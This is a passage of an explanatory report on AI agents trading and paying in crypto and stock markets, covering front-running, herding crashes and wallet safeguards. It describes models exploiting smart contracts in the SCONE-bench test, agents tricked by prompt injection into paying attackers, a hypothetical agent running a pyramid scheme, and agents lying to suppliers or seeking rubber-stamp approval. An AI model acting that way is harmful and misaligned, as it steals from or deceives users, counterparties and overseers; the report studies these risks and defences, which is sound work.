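If the strategy is secret, its developer could be that insider. The proof establishes only that an unfair algorithm must be at least partly secret, because an insider can do better than every outsider only by knowing something they don't. A secret algorithm is not always unfair, because the secret may be worthless to a trader, and an honest developer may decline to use it. But investors cannot easily check whether their developer is honest. All seven AI crypto projects that Fábrega and colleagues surveyed kept their strategies private.

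Publishing the strategy removes the insider's advantage, but it also lets anyone run a copy and predict the next trade. Sending the order privately doesn't help, because a front-runner with a copy can predict the order without seeing it. A transparent algorithm would count as fair even if outsiders took most of its profit, since they would all have the same opportunity.

Fábrega and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a tight price limit, as in the example with the pool, loses nothing in a single encounter with an attacker. But in repeated encounters, the attacker can buy enough coins to push the price above the limit, so that the algorithm's order fails, and threaten to keep doing this until the algorithm accepts a looser limit. An algorithm that expects to make $100 per trade earns more by giving up $20 each time than by having every trade blocked.

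Blocking trades costs the attacker money too, so the threat might not be credible. The proof assumes that the attacker can commit to the threat in advance, for instance with a smart contract that carries it out automatically. It also treats all attackers as a single attacker who controls the order of trades. The result shows what attackers could force an algorithm to accept under these assumptions, but real attackers may achieve less.

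Fábrega and colleagues also simulated the losses, using data from the Uniswap exchange between June 2024 and July 2025. Their simulated algorithm knew future prices perfectly. In one typical run, sandwich attacks on the transparent version reduced its profit by 27.6%. An attacker that copied each trade one block earlier captured nearly all the profit the algorithm would have made. When the algorithm was private but leaked only whether it was about to buy or sell before each trade, its profit still fell by 17.8%. These percentages are not estimates for real agents, because real agents lack perfect forecasts and may have little profit to steal.

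An agent can also reveal its strategy by trading predictably. Heimbach and colleagues found attackers on Base who apparently didn't need to see pending trades, because their victims traded so predictably. Fábrega and colleagues suggest letting secure hardware choose the moment or the exact trade at random, so that even the developer cannot predict it. They also suggest paying anyone who proves they can predict an agent's trades. Randomness helps only to some extent, because an agent that believes a coin will rise cannot choose at random between buying and selling it.

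Conventional investment firms face the same dilemma. They keep their strategies secret, and investor-protection law restricts how insiders may use them. Many crypto agents also keep their strategies secret but lack this legal protection, which adds to the risks for token holders who have already lost money in other ways.

### Finding flaws that are worth money

Unlike front-running, which exploits a market's rules, theft exploits mistakes in its code. A smart contract runs as written, even when the code is wrong. In November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in Balancer, a trading application, to take more than $120 million of other users' funds. Anthropic points out that smart contracts are a convenient test of AI models' hacking skills, because researchers can run an attack in a simulation and measure the theft in dollars.

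The resulting test, SCONE-bench, contains 405 contracts that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. CyberInsider reports that the researchers focused on 34 contracts exploited after March 2025, so the models could not have learned about the attacks in training. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together found working attacks on 19 of them, worth $4.6 million in simulated thefts. Schneier on Security's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* quotes the researchers calling this sum a "concrete lower bound" on the possible economic harm.

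Every contract in that test had a known flaw, so it did not measure how often searching ordinary contracts would be profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* describes a second experiment that comes closer, in which agents examined 2,849 new contracts and found two previously unknown flaws. GPT-5's simulated thefts brought in $3,694, and using the model cost about $3,476.

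The profit was only $218, but checking each contract cost about $1.22, and halving that cost would make the profit about nine times as large, even if the model found nothing more. The study used models from 2025. The best models of late 2026 are much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so that profit is a poor guide to what a thief could earn now. Cheaper searches also help defenders, who can check a contract before anyone puts money in it.

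Theft would give a self-funding agent income without requiring it to satisfy a client. SCONE-bench shows that models can attack the contracts, but not that an agent would choose to, because the researchers told the models to do it. That ability makes the experiments on agents that are losing money more important.

### Deceiving an agent into paying

An agent's wallet is also worth stealing from. Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that agents working on blockchains often need access to private keys, which makes the agents a target. An attacker may try to extract the key or influence the agent's decisions. An attacker who persuades the agent to sign a payment does not have to break any cryptography, and the blockchain treats the payment as valid.

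Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both instructions and information as text. An agent may read a stranger's message or web page and treat something in it as a command, which security researchers call prompt injection. A study by Patlan and colleagues, cited by Fábrega and colleagues, found such weaknesses in ElizaOS. Agents can also fall for ordinary fraud, as vending-machine agents did when they paid dishonest wholesalers.

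Romandini and colleagues describe a component of ElizaOS that scores proposed transactions for risk, using the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks those it rates too risky. This score is less useful when the token is sound but the risk comes from the recipient.

Allen and colleagues argue that training models to resist manipulation will not be enough as agents gain more autonomy and access, and that the surrounding system has to provide protection too. A spending limit, for example, reduces what a thief can gain by fooling an agent, even though it does not make the agent harder to fool.

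### Which countermeasures change the incentive

*Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) sorts defences against front-running into four groups, which hide transactions, auction the right to order them, redistribute the profits, or redesign the application. The groups differ in how they affect the $180 that the front-runner made in the example.

If two bots can both attack the trade, they may each bid nearly $180 in an auction for position. Most of the profit then goes to the builder and the validator, and the buyer still receives only 7.58 coins.

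Private orders can remove the profit from front-running, as long as nobody who handles them reveals or misuses them. Mancino and Rezzoli found that 37% of users switched to private orders within 60 days of their first sandwich attack in the public queue, and 54% after their seventh. The attacks may not have caused all of this switching, since private orders were becoming more common anyway, rising from 32% to 50% of all Ethereum transactions between November 2024 and February 2025.

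Heimbach and colleagues found that many of the attacks on private orders probably came through services that show pending trades to selected bots. The bots bid for the right to back-run the trades, and the user gets part of the proceeds. The services forbid front-running, but about 63% of the attacked private trades on Ethereum had passed through at least one of them. This does not prove that the services leaked the trades, which may also have been exposed elsewhere. Private trades also became public when the network discarded a block that had already been broadcast, which led to another 2,576 attacks.

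Removing the public queue can produce other unwanted behaviour. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) describes rollups where bots cannot see pending trades, so they send large numbers of speculative transactions that check for an opportunity only when they run. Processing trades in order of arrival has a similar weakness, because it rewards speed instead of high fees. Tron uses this rule, and its founder claimed that it prevented about 98% of front-running, but the attacks there are consistent with bots winning races to the block producer.

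In a batch auction, it doesn't matter which order arrives first within a short period. The exchange collects all the orders that arrive in, say, ten seconds and fills them at a single price. A front-runner that bought and sold in the same batch would pay and receive the same price, so it would gain nothing. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions for stock markets in a 2015 paper, which *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) cites.

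The front-runner could still wait for the next batch to sell. Suppose the pool in the example gives the buyer and the front-runner equal shares for their $1,000 each. Both receive 8.33 coins, and the front-runner could later sell its coins for a profit of about $91. But it no longer controls which trades happen before it sells, and anyone else who owns the coin could sell at the raised price first.

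A rule that eliminated all trading around other people's orders would also eliminate trades that correct prices. Without a front-runner, the buyer's $1,000 purchase raises the pool's price to $121. If the coin still costs $100 elsewhere, an arbitrageur can buy 9.09 coins there for $909 and sell them to the pool for $1,000. This brings the pool's price back to $100, and the buyer keeps all 9.09 coins. Daian and colleagues note that exchanges of this type need constant arbitrage to keep their prices in line with the wider market.

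Mancino and Sevim cite an estimate that arbitrage between conventional and decentralised crypto exchanges yielded $233.8 million from August 2023 to March 2025. Whether accurate prices are worth that much is disputed. According to Daian and colleagues, many economists hold the controversial view that the race between fast traders is zero-sum, with one trader's gain coming from another.

The most promising designs therefore try to stop front-running while still allowing arbitrage. A service that allows only back-running could return part of the $91 profit as a rebate to the buyer whose trade created it. Encrypting trades until their order is final would also prevent most sandwich attacks, but Heimbach and colleagues warn that it could delay price corrections and reduce these rebates.

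## When many agents trade alike

A crash can hurt everyone who has to sell, whereas front-running takes money from one trader at a time. A crash can also start with trades that each make sense on their own. When a price falls, some owners sell to limit their losses or repay a loan. Their sales lower the price further, which gives other owners the same reasons to sell. People who would normally buy may hold back until they know why the price is falling. AI agents could make such a crash worse if many of them react to the same event in the same way at the same time.

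### A chain of forced sales

Suppose five people each own 100 coins, priced at $100 a coin, and have borrowed against them. Each lender may sell the coins once they are worth only 125% of the loan. Bad news lowers the price to $95, and every forced sale of 100 coins then lowers it by another $4:

| Borrower | Loan | Lender sells at or below | Price after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7,600 | $95 | $91 |
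| B | $7,360 | $92 | $87 |
| C | $7,040 | $88 | $83 |
| D | $6,720 | $84 | $79 |
| E | $5,600 | $70 | No sale |

The forced sales have turned a 5% fall into a 21% fall. Yet no lender made a mistake, because each sold in time to recover its whole loan.

The result depends heavily on how many buyers there are. If, with more buyers, each forced sale lowered the price by only $2, the first would bring it to $93, just above the price at which B's lender can sell, and the chain would stop there. The same loans and news can therefore produce a fall of 7% or 21%.

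Crypto traders often borrow through perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader might put down $1,000 to control a $10,000 position. A price fall of about 10% then wipes out the deposit, as *Autodeleveraging* (2025) explains. The exchange's software automatically closes (liquidates) losing positions to keep losses from exceeding deposits.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

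The best-documented case of automated selling that triggered more selling happened long before language models could trade. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated it, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their report at length.

At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

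This rule keeps the seller a small part of the market, but it also speeds up selling in a panic, when volume rises as traders rapidly pass the same contracts between them. If the market trades 5,000 contracts in a minute, the seller must sell 450. If it trades 40,000, the seller must sell 3,600, even if no new buyers have arrived. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times as high as earlier in the day.

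High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second, were among the first to buy the contracts. Other firms bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. In 13 minutes, the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1%. By then, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

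The exchange's software then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Some individual shares kept falling, partly because of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a set level. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. levels.

In a survey that June, over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as the main contributors to the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. When a price was about to move, their programs took the last contracts available at the old price before slower traders could. In a falling market, that meant selling to the last few buyers at that price. In *Crash Cart*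 (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner likewise wrote that the crash had "no one culprit".

The official report is not fully independent support for this conclusion, because its account of the trigger drew partly on an early version of the same research. Kirilenko and colleagues also could not measure how much the fast traders' behaviour cost market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, because the CFTC had closed academics' access to the data they needed. The records are much better evidence of what happened than of how far the price would have fallen without the fast traders.

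### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, a US tariff announcement set off heavy selling of cryptocurrencies. CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations* reports that bitcoin fell from about $122,600 to $104,800. Smaller coins did worse, and one, ATOM, briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on the exchange Binance.

Estimates of the forced selling differ by a factor of two. CryptoSlate's *Weekend ‘Crypto Black Friday’ liquidation cascade* puts it at $19 billion to $20 billion in 24 hours, more than half of it on Hyperliquid. Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counts $9.89 billion in 14 hours, 70% of it within 40 minutes. Amberdata's total is less than CryptoSlate's figure for Hyperliquid alone, so the two probably define liquidations or collect the data differently.

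Automation played a large part, since the exchanges' software closed the positions. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* describes liquidations before owners could react and frozen screens that kept some traders from moving money to save their positions. Many traders also used one deposit to back all their positions. This is efficient in calm markets, but it meant that a collapse in one coin could force the sale of others.

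When liquidations do not cover the losses, an exchange may turn to auto-deleveraging, which closes the profitable positions on the other side of the trade. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) finds that Hyperliquid closed about $2.05 billion of positions this way that day, mostly within five minutes. Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* points out that this can ruin a careful trader. Someone who owns coins and has bet the same amount on their price falling should lose nothing in a crash, but if the exchange closes the bet, the trader is left with only the falling coins.

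The software followed fixed rules, so none of this requires AI. The market data do not show how many of the traders were AI agents, but the accounts that agents traded for themselves were probably too small to matter. The Alpha Arena accounts, for example, together held only $42,400 seven weeks later.

It is also hard to tell how much of the fall came from the news and how much from the forced sales. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven crypto crashes and finds that this was one of two with no sign of growing price instability beforehand. That fits an outside shock, but another tariff-related crash, in April 2025, did show such signs. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) reports that Binance no longer provides its records of individual liquidations, so researchers without commercial data have to infer them from other trading figures.

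### Why a thousand agents may count as one or two

Independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If one agent sells too early and another too late, the price may hardly move. Agents that run on the same model, or read the same data, are likely to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* forecasters all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

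effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten language models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. In this formula, that corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.68. At that correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent forecasters.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve System, prove a similar result for losses in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The part of the risk that comes from a shared model does not shrink, however many agents use it. They conclude that it is necessary to limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove this risk. But their proof assumes that a review cannot stop an irreversible action in time, which fits a blockchain payment better than an order that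 a broker can hold back. Their numbers are illustrative, so the work shows how the danger could arise but does not measure how large it is today.

### One false headline

Wang and Saxena measured how similarly models react to news. GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 300 shares in a company and an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating its accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares. All three also sold everything when they saw the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes in 2000.

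The models reacted differently to a false tweet that hackers sent from the Associated Press's account in 2013. DeepSeek nearly always sold. Luna almost always kept its shares, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, but in 96% when it said "the President". Gemini often recognised the original as a hoax, so it was probably remembering the event rather than judging the claim, and such memory offers no protection against a new hoax.

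Wang and Saxena then built these decisions into a simulated market for a thinly traded share priced at $100. Each agent owned 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more.

Speed mattered more than the number of shares. An ordinary seller who sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. Four hundred agents who together owned the same number sold within about four minutes, and the price fell by an average of 9.6%. A crash that began elsewhere was also deeper when the agents were faster. The price fell 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents deciding every four minutes, and 35.9% when they decided every minute.

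Mixing the three models did not prevent the headline crash, because all three tend to sell on such news. It did limit the damage in the crash that began elsewhere, since Luna does not sell just because the price is falling. Varying the agents' timing also helped. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 still crashed it in 97%.

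In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena note that this is about 1% of the agent trading accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison makes a crash look easier to cause than it is, because those 1,500 agents would together have to own $45 million of the same stock and make similar decisions, while real accounts are presumably spread over many stocks.

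### Markets made up of language models

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the other traders were simple formulas. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) instead had six language models set the price together, in an experiment that researchers had earlier run with people. In each of 50 rounds, every participant forecast the price of an asset that paid a dividend averaging 3 per round, while cash earned 5% interest. The price followed from the forecasts:

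price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The asset is worth 60, because 3 is 5% of 60. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so a shared forecast well above the asset's worth still turns out to be nearly accurate.

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of the same model in each market. Three models kept the price at or very near 60, and one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, forecast exactly 60 throughout. Five others produced bubbles, in which the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds, and four of these did so every time. The other seven formed no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased. Many of the models were steadier than the human groups, which had formed bubbles in five out of six markets.

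Mixing models made the outcome unpredictable. Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market. Only two of the six formed bubbles when they traded with copies of themselves. In the mixed market, bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm.

The steadier models joined in because a forecast earned nothing if its error exceeded 7, so they could not earn anything by forecasting 60 once the price had passed 67. When Gemini 3 Flash traded with five copies of a bubble-forming model, it began predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 per round and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini earned only 320 in the same position but dampened the swings. An operator choosing between the two by profit would therefore have kept Gemini 3 Flash, even though it destabilised the market.

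Other experiments also had mixed results. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic studies of herding, in which people copy earlier traders instead of relying on their own information. Nagaraj and Lee report that the models made rational decisions 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for people. The models mostly relied on their own information, which could mean fewer bubbles, but they could be led to herd by instructions to maximise profit. Herding can be sensible, because other people's trades may reveal something they know. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found human-like biases and bubbles among models trading with each other, but also found that changing their instructions could steady the market.

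Hansen and Lee's result is compatible with Wang and Saxena's, because agents that never copy each other will still sell together if they run on similar models and read the same headline. This differs from the tacit collusion that can arise among pricing agents, since no agent needs to expect anything from the others.

### What regulators fear, and on what evidence

The Bank of England's financial policy committee warned in a report that AI systems could converge on similar strategies, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. The committee also said the systems might learn that volatility is profitable and create it on purpose. In June 2026, the Bank's deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents responding identically to one signal could cause a "market meltdown", according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents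 could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to test which features of an agent's design lead to herding, according to Breeden, quoted in Computer Weekly. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

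*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) summarises a 2024 analysis by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, and work by the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements. These bodies expect AI to improve efficiency and monitoring, but they too worry about models that behave alike, as well as about dependence on outside suppliers. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann point out in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) that financial crises are rare and differ from one another, so machine learning has few examples to learn from. An operator may therefore learn little from an agent's good record in calm markets about how it will behave in a crash.

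Trading records from 2010 and 2025 support the claim that automated selling can trigger more automated selling. The evidence that language models sometimes react alike comes from laboratory tests. The claim that they will move a real market is still a prediction, and whether it comes true depends on how much money they come to manage and how much they differ from one another. Economists have methods for measuring herding from trading records, but *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, found no study that had applied them to agents trading live.

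### Pausing a market that never closes

A circuit breaker halts trading after a sharp price move. The most encouraging example is the five-second pause in 2010. Prices recovered afterwards, although one case isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. Kirilenko and colleagues favour such short pauses, followed by an organised reopening that brings buyers back together.

A circuit breaker can also fail to trigger during a crash. US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares if the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band that extends 5% above and below its average over the previous five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their simulation, but it never paused trading in 300 runs with the false headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

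Crypto markets pose a harder problem. As Zhu and Cai note, they trade around the clock on many separate exchanges. If one exchange pauses, the price can keep falling on the others. Suppose an exchange halts the coin in the earlier example at $95, before A's lender has sold, and the price elsewhere has fallen to $70 by the time trading resumes. A's coins would then fetch at most $7,000, so the lender would lose at least $600. If the price had recovered during the pause, A would have kept the coins and nobody would have lost anything. A pause helps when a fall is temporary and can do harm when it lasts, and nobody knows during the pause which will happen.

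*Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that where traders keep control of their own funds, a crypto exchange often cannot collect a debt later, so its rules have to cover the loss immediately. Breeden said that the Bank of England and its partners are considering safeguards that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. That would be difficult where some of the exchanges are smart contracts that no one can pause. A more modest improvement would be to base liquidations on prices from several exchanges, which Seward & Kissel suggests might have changed the outcome in October 2025.

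Controls on the agents themselves do not require exchanges to act together. Wang and Saxena tested two that work without input from the language model. One blocks an agent's new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, and the other stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. With both in place, the false headline lowered the price by 1.1% instead of 9.6%, and the agents no longer deepened the crash that began elsewhere. The controls also caused some unnecessary interruptions. In a calm hour, the first control halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

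The loss limit needs to stop the agent instead of selling its shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with a stop-loss order at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. US and EU rules already require limits outside the trading program for many conventional automated traders. None of the seven published trading-agent programs that Wang and Saxena inspected enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model.

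Even a well-designed limit would be less effective in crypto than in this simulation, where the agents owned their shares outright. An agent that has borrowed to trade can stop placing orders, but the exchange will still sell its position when the deposit runs low.

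## Limits built into wallets and payment systems

Limits outside the language model can restrict an agent's payments as well as its trades. They matter most when an agent pays in cryptocurrency, because normally nobody can reverse a completed transfer. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that this and other features of blockchains let agents cause kinds of harm that they could not cause with ordinary money.

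### Why cryptocurrency could make harm harder to stop

Marino and Juels blame four properties of blockchains. No bank or government controls a blockchain (sovereignty), and nobody can easily change its records (immutability). Accounts carry long codes instead of people's names (pseudonymity), and smart contracts let strangers do business without trusting each other (trustless transactions).

Their main example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme in the form of a smart contract. The paper's 2026 revision still sorts the possible harms into the same three categories:

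| Category | In the example | What a bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Nobody can remove the contract, so it keeps attracting victims | Refuse payments, freeze the account and sometimes reverse transfers |
| Anonymity | Investigators cannot trace the scheme to the agent | Identify the account holder |
| Automaticity | The agent uses the proceeds to offer a reward for a crime, which a contract pays automatically | Refuse to pay, so the criminal would have to trust the agent |

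"Autonomy" here differs from execution autonomy, which is the agent's own ability to keep running. The pyramid scheme could keep taking money after someone switched off the agent that wrote it.

Holding the agent's money in an ordinary bank account would limit these harms but not prevent them, because a bank can block only what it recognises as suspicious. If the agent ran its scheme through a company's account, the deposits might look like normal sales until victims complained. The bank could then stop the scheme and perhaps recover some of the money. Marino and Juels therefore go too far when they write that these harms do not arise when agents use ordinary money.

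They also acknowledge that blockchains are less lawless than the four properties suggest. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers, and the public record can help investigators trace a payment. Ethereum's users have reversed transactions at least once. Some smart contracts also include a way to shut them down, though an agent that wanted to defraud people could leave it out.

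### Spending caps

In one real case from the paper, an agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. A cap of $1,000 per payment would have blocked the transfer.

EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* reports that Coinbase customers who let an agent trade through their accounts can cap the size of each trade and the total over any 24 hours. Coinbase introduced these controls on 11 November 2026 and enforces the caps on its own servers, so the agent cannot change them. But the caps are optional, and an agent whose owner sets none can place orders of any size. They also do not apply when an agent closes a position, which makes sense because a cap could otherwise prevent it from exiting a losing trade.

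A customer can also choose a loss threshold. When the agent's losses reach it, the agent can't trade until the customer turns trading back on. This limits slow losses that a cap would allow. Suppose an agent with a daily cap of $500 trades the full amount every day and loses 2% of it. It never exceeds its cap, but it loses $10 a day, so a loss threshold of $200 would stop it after 20 days. Coinbase's threshold halts trading without selling the agent's holdings, like the loss limit that worked in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

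Payments through x402 have a separate cap of 5 USDC each. An agent could still spend $1,000 by making 200 payments, though Coinbase notes that other account controls may apply. A customer can tell the agent to spend no more than $1 on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce this instruction as a budget.

### Lists of permitted recipients

Marino and Juels also mention AIxbt, an agent that sent an attacker about $100,000 in ether, Ethereum's own currency, after the attacker slipped it a command. If its wallet could have paid only approved addresses, the command would have failed.

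Coinbase's trading service does not let the agent withdraw money from the customer's account, and it limits the agent's x402 payments to data providers that Coinbase has selected. Circle, the company that issues USDC, runs a marketplace of x402 services for agents and checks every seller against sanctions lists (Circle, 2026).

This kind of list blocks direct payments to strangers, but it doesn't show that an approved seller's data are good. Coinbase reminds customers that a successful payment does not guarantee usable data. An agent can also lose money to a stranger without paying one directly. If someone persuades it to buy a nearly worthless coin at a high price on an exchange, the seller gets the money through an ordinary trade.

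Lists of approved addresses become less useful as the agent's job gets broader. An agent that buys the same three data feeds every day needs only three approved addresses, but one looking for the cheapest supplier has to deal with sellers its operator has never heard of.

### Human approval

ChatGPT Wallet requires the user to review and approve each purchase. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the payment network issues a substitute card number only after approval, and that the system keeps a record of what the user allowed. Reviewing purchases would let the user catch an order for 100 printers instead of one, but it would not reveal that the agent had lied to get a discount.

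A face or fingerprint scan shows that the right person approved the purchase, but not that they read the request carefully. Marino and Juels suggest asking for human approval only when a transaction looks unusual, which would give people fewer requests to read. They also call for research into how agents might deceive people into giving "rubber-stamp approval".

Approving every purchase is impractical for the small payments that x402 was made for. At five seconds each, approving 1,000 ten-cent payments, worth $100 in total, would take 83 minutes. Coinbase does not support x402 in its official ChatGPT plugin, which asks customers to confirm every order. Customers who want x402 need a different connection, which also lets the agent trade without approval for each order.

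With that connection, whether the agent asks before placing an order can depend on the model. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed the order and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT placed it straight away. A model's habit of asking is a weaker safeguard than a confirmation step that the agent cannot skip. OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods, so even ChatGPT Wallet may come to depend more on those limits than on approval.

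### Several signatures

A multi-signature wallet releases money only when a payment has been signed with enough of its keys, for example two out of three. An agent with one key could prepare a payment but could not make it alone, and a thief who stole only that key could not empty the wallet.

Marino and Juels suggest giving the other keys to people or to more trusted agents. A second agent can work as fast as the first, but it may make the same mistakes. If each agent wrongly approves 10% of fraudulent payments and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.68, the figure implied by the prediction-market study of ten language models, both would approve about 7%. Two copies of the same model reading the same convincing message could approve even more. A signer that applies fixed rules, or a person who phones the recipient, would be more likely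 to notice fraud that the first agent missed.

### Delays and escrow

A delay gives people time to cancel a payment before it becomes final. With a 24-hour delay on payments above $1,000, the operator of Lobstar Wilde would have had a day to notice the $450,000 transfer. But a delay doesn't help if nobody is monitoring the payments, and it doesn't work for an agent that needs to trade or buy data within seconds. A seller may also refuse to deliver until the payment is final.

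Reversible transactions, which Marino and Juels list among the ideas worth studying, have a similar purpose but move the risk to the seller, because a dishonest buyer could take the goods and then reverse the payment.

Escrow protects both sides better. A third party or a smart contract holds the buyer's money and releases it when the goods arrive. The vending-machine agents that paid fraudulent wholesalers would have kept their money if someone reliable had confirmed that nothing arrived. Confirmation is difficult because a smart contract can check that a file has arrived, but not whether a market report is accurate. Buyer and seller therefore still need someone to settle disputes about quality.

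Escrow can also help criminals. It assures each side that the money is there and that the other cannot run off with it. The same assurance makes a reward for a crime credible, which the paper categorises as automaticity. The operator of a payment system could refuse to hold money for an illegal job if it knew what the job was, but when any agent can write and publish a smart contract, there is no operator to refuse it.

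### Identity checks for agents

Banks have long had to verify who their customers are, and some payment companies now want to do the same for AI agents. Gordon (2026) reports in *‘Know your agent’* that Ant International, the global payments arm of China's Ant Group, began working with Mastercard and Visa in September on a shared way to recognise trusted agents. Zhuoqun Bian, who runs another Ant company, said a bank needs to find out who the agent is, who owns it and who authorised it.

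Sellers have trouble answering these questions on their own. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) describes how Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, two weeks after its launch. Meta says that Muse asks its user to approve every transaction. But the approval happens inside Muse, so Amazon cannot tell whether the user agreed, and Muse does not identify itself as an agent while it browses. Proof, an identity-verification company, has proposed a protocol called x401 that lets a website demand evidence of who is behind an agent, checked against a government ID and a biometric signature.

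Such checks make anonymity less of a problem where sellers require them, but an agent that fails one can still buy from a seller that accepts any wallet with money in it. If few sellers ask for identification, honest agents will bear most of the inconvenience.

A verified identity is also weaker evidence of how an agent will behave than of how a person will. A company can replace the model behind a verified agent overnight, and Andon Labs found large differences in honesty between models from the same developer. Gordon cites the International Monetary Fund's observation that, even without a change of model, an agent may respond differently to the same prompt, whereas a payment system has to give the same answer every time. Suppliers who know an agent's identity know whom to complain about if they are cheated, but they still can't tell beforehand whether the agent will lie.

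Ant International's Account for Agent verifies which agent is using the account, monitors its activity in real time, and lets the business intervene, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). The agents can make payments as small as $0.000001, so the monitoring must be largely automatic. Ant also promises to cover all losses if a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction, whereas Coinbase leaves the risk with its customers. This promise gives Ant a reason to look for those two kinds of failure, which do not include the agent deceiving a supplier.

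### How much of an agent's money someone can freeze

USDC, the coin agents use most, can be taken away from its holder, though people sometimes describe cryptocurrency as money that no one can take away. *AI Agents Are Starting to Pay for Things in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that USDC accounts for 98.8% of agents' transaction volume. That number comes from Circle, which benefits from appearing dominant. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, had earlier put USDC's share of agents' x402 payments in the second quarter of 2026 at 99.3%.

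A share close to 100% is plausible for x402, where USDC is the usual means of payment, but it measures agents' spending rather than their holdings. Truth Terminal's wallet held mostly memecoins, and the agents that Yu and colleagues studied all had small tokens among their main holdings. Payment figures also include traffic other than agents' spending. Daodu cites a Chainalysis warning that memecoin activity drove much of the surge in x402 payments in late 2025.

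A stablecoin is a smart contract that records everyone's balance, and its issuer can keep some control over that contract. Marino and Juels, citing documents from Circle and its competitor Tether, write that the contracts let issuers block particular addresses and freeze or confiscate funds. An agent whose address is blocked still has its private key but can no longer spend its USDC.

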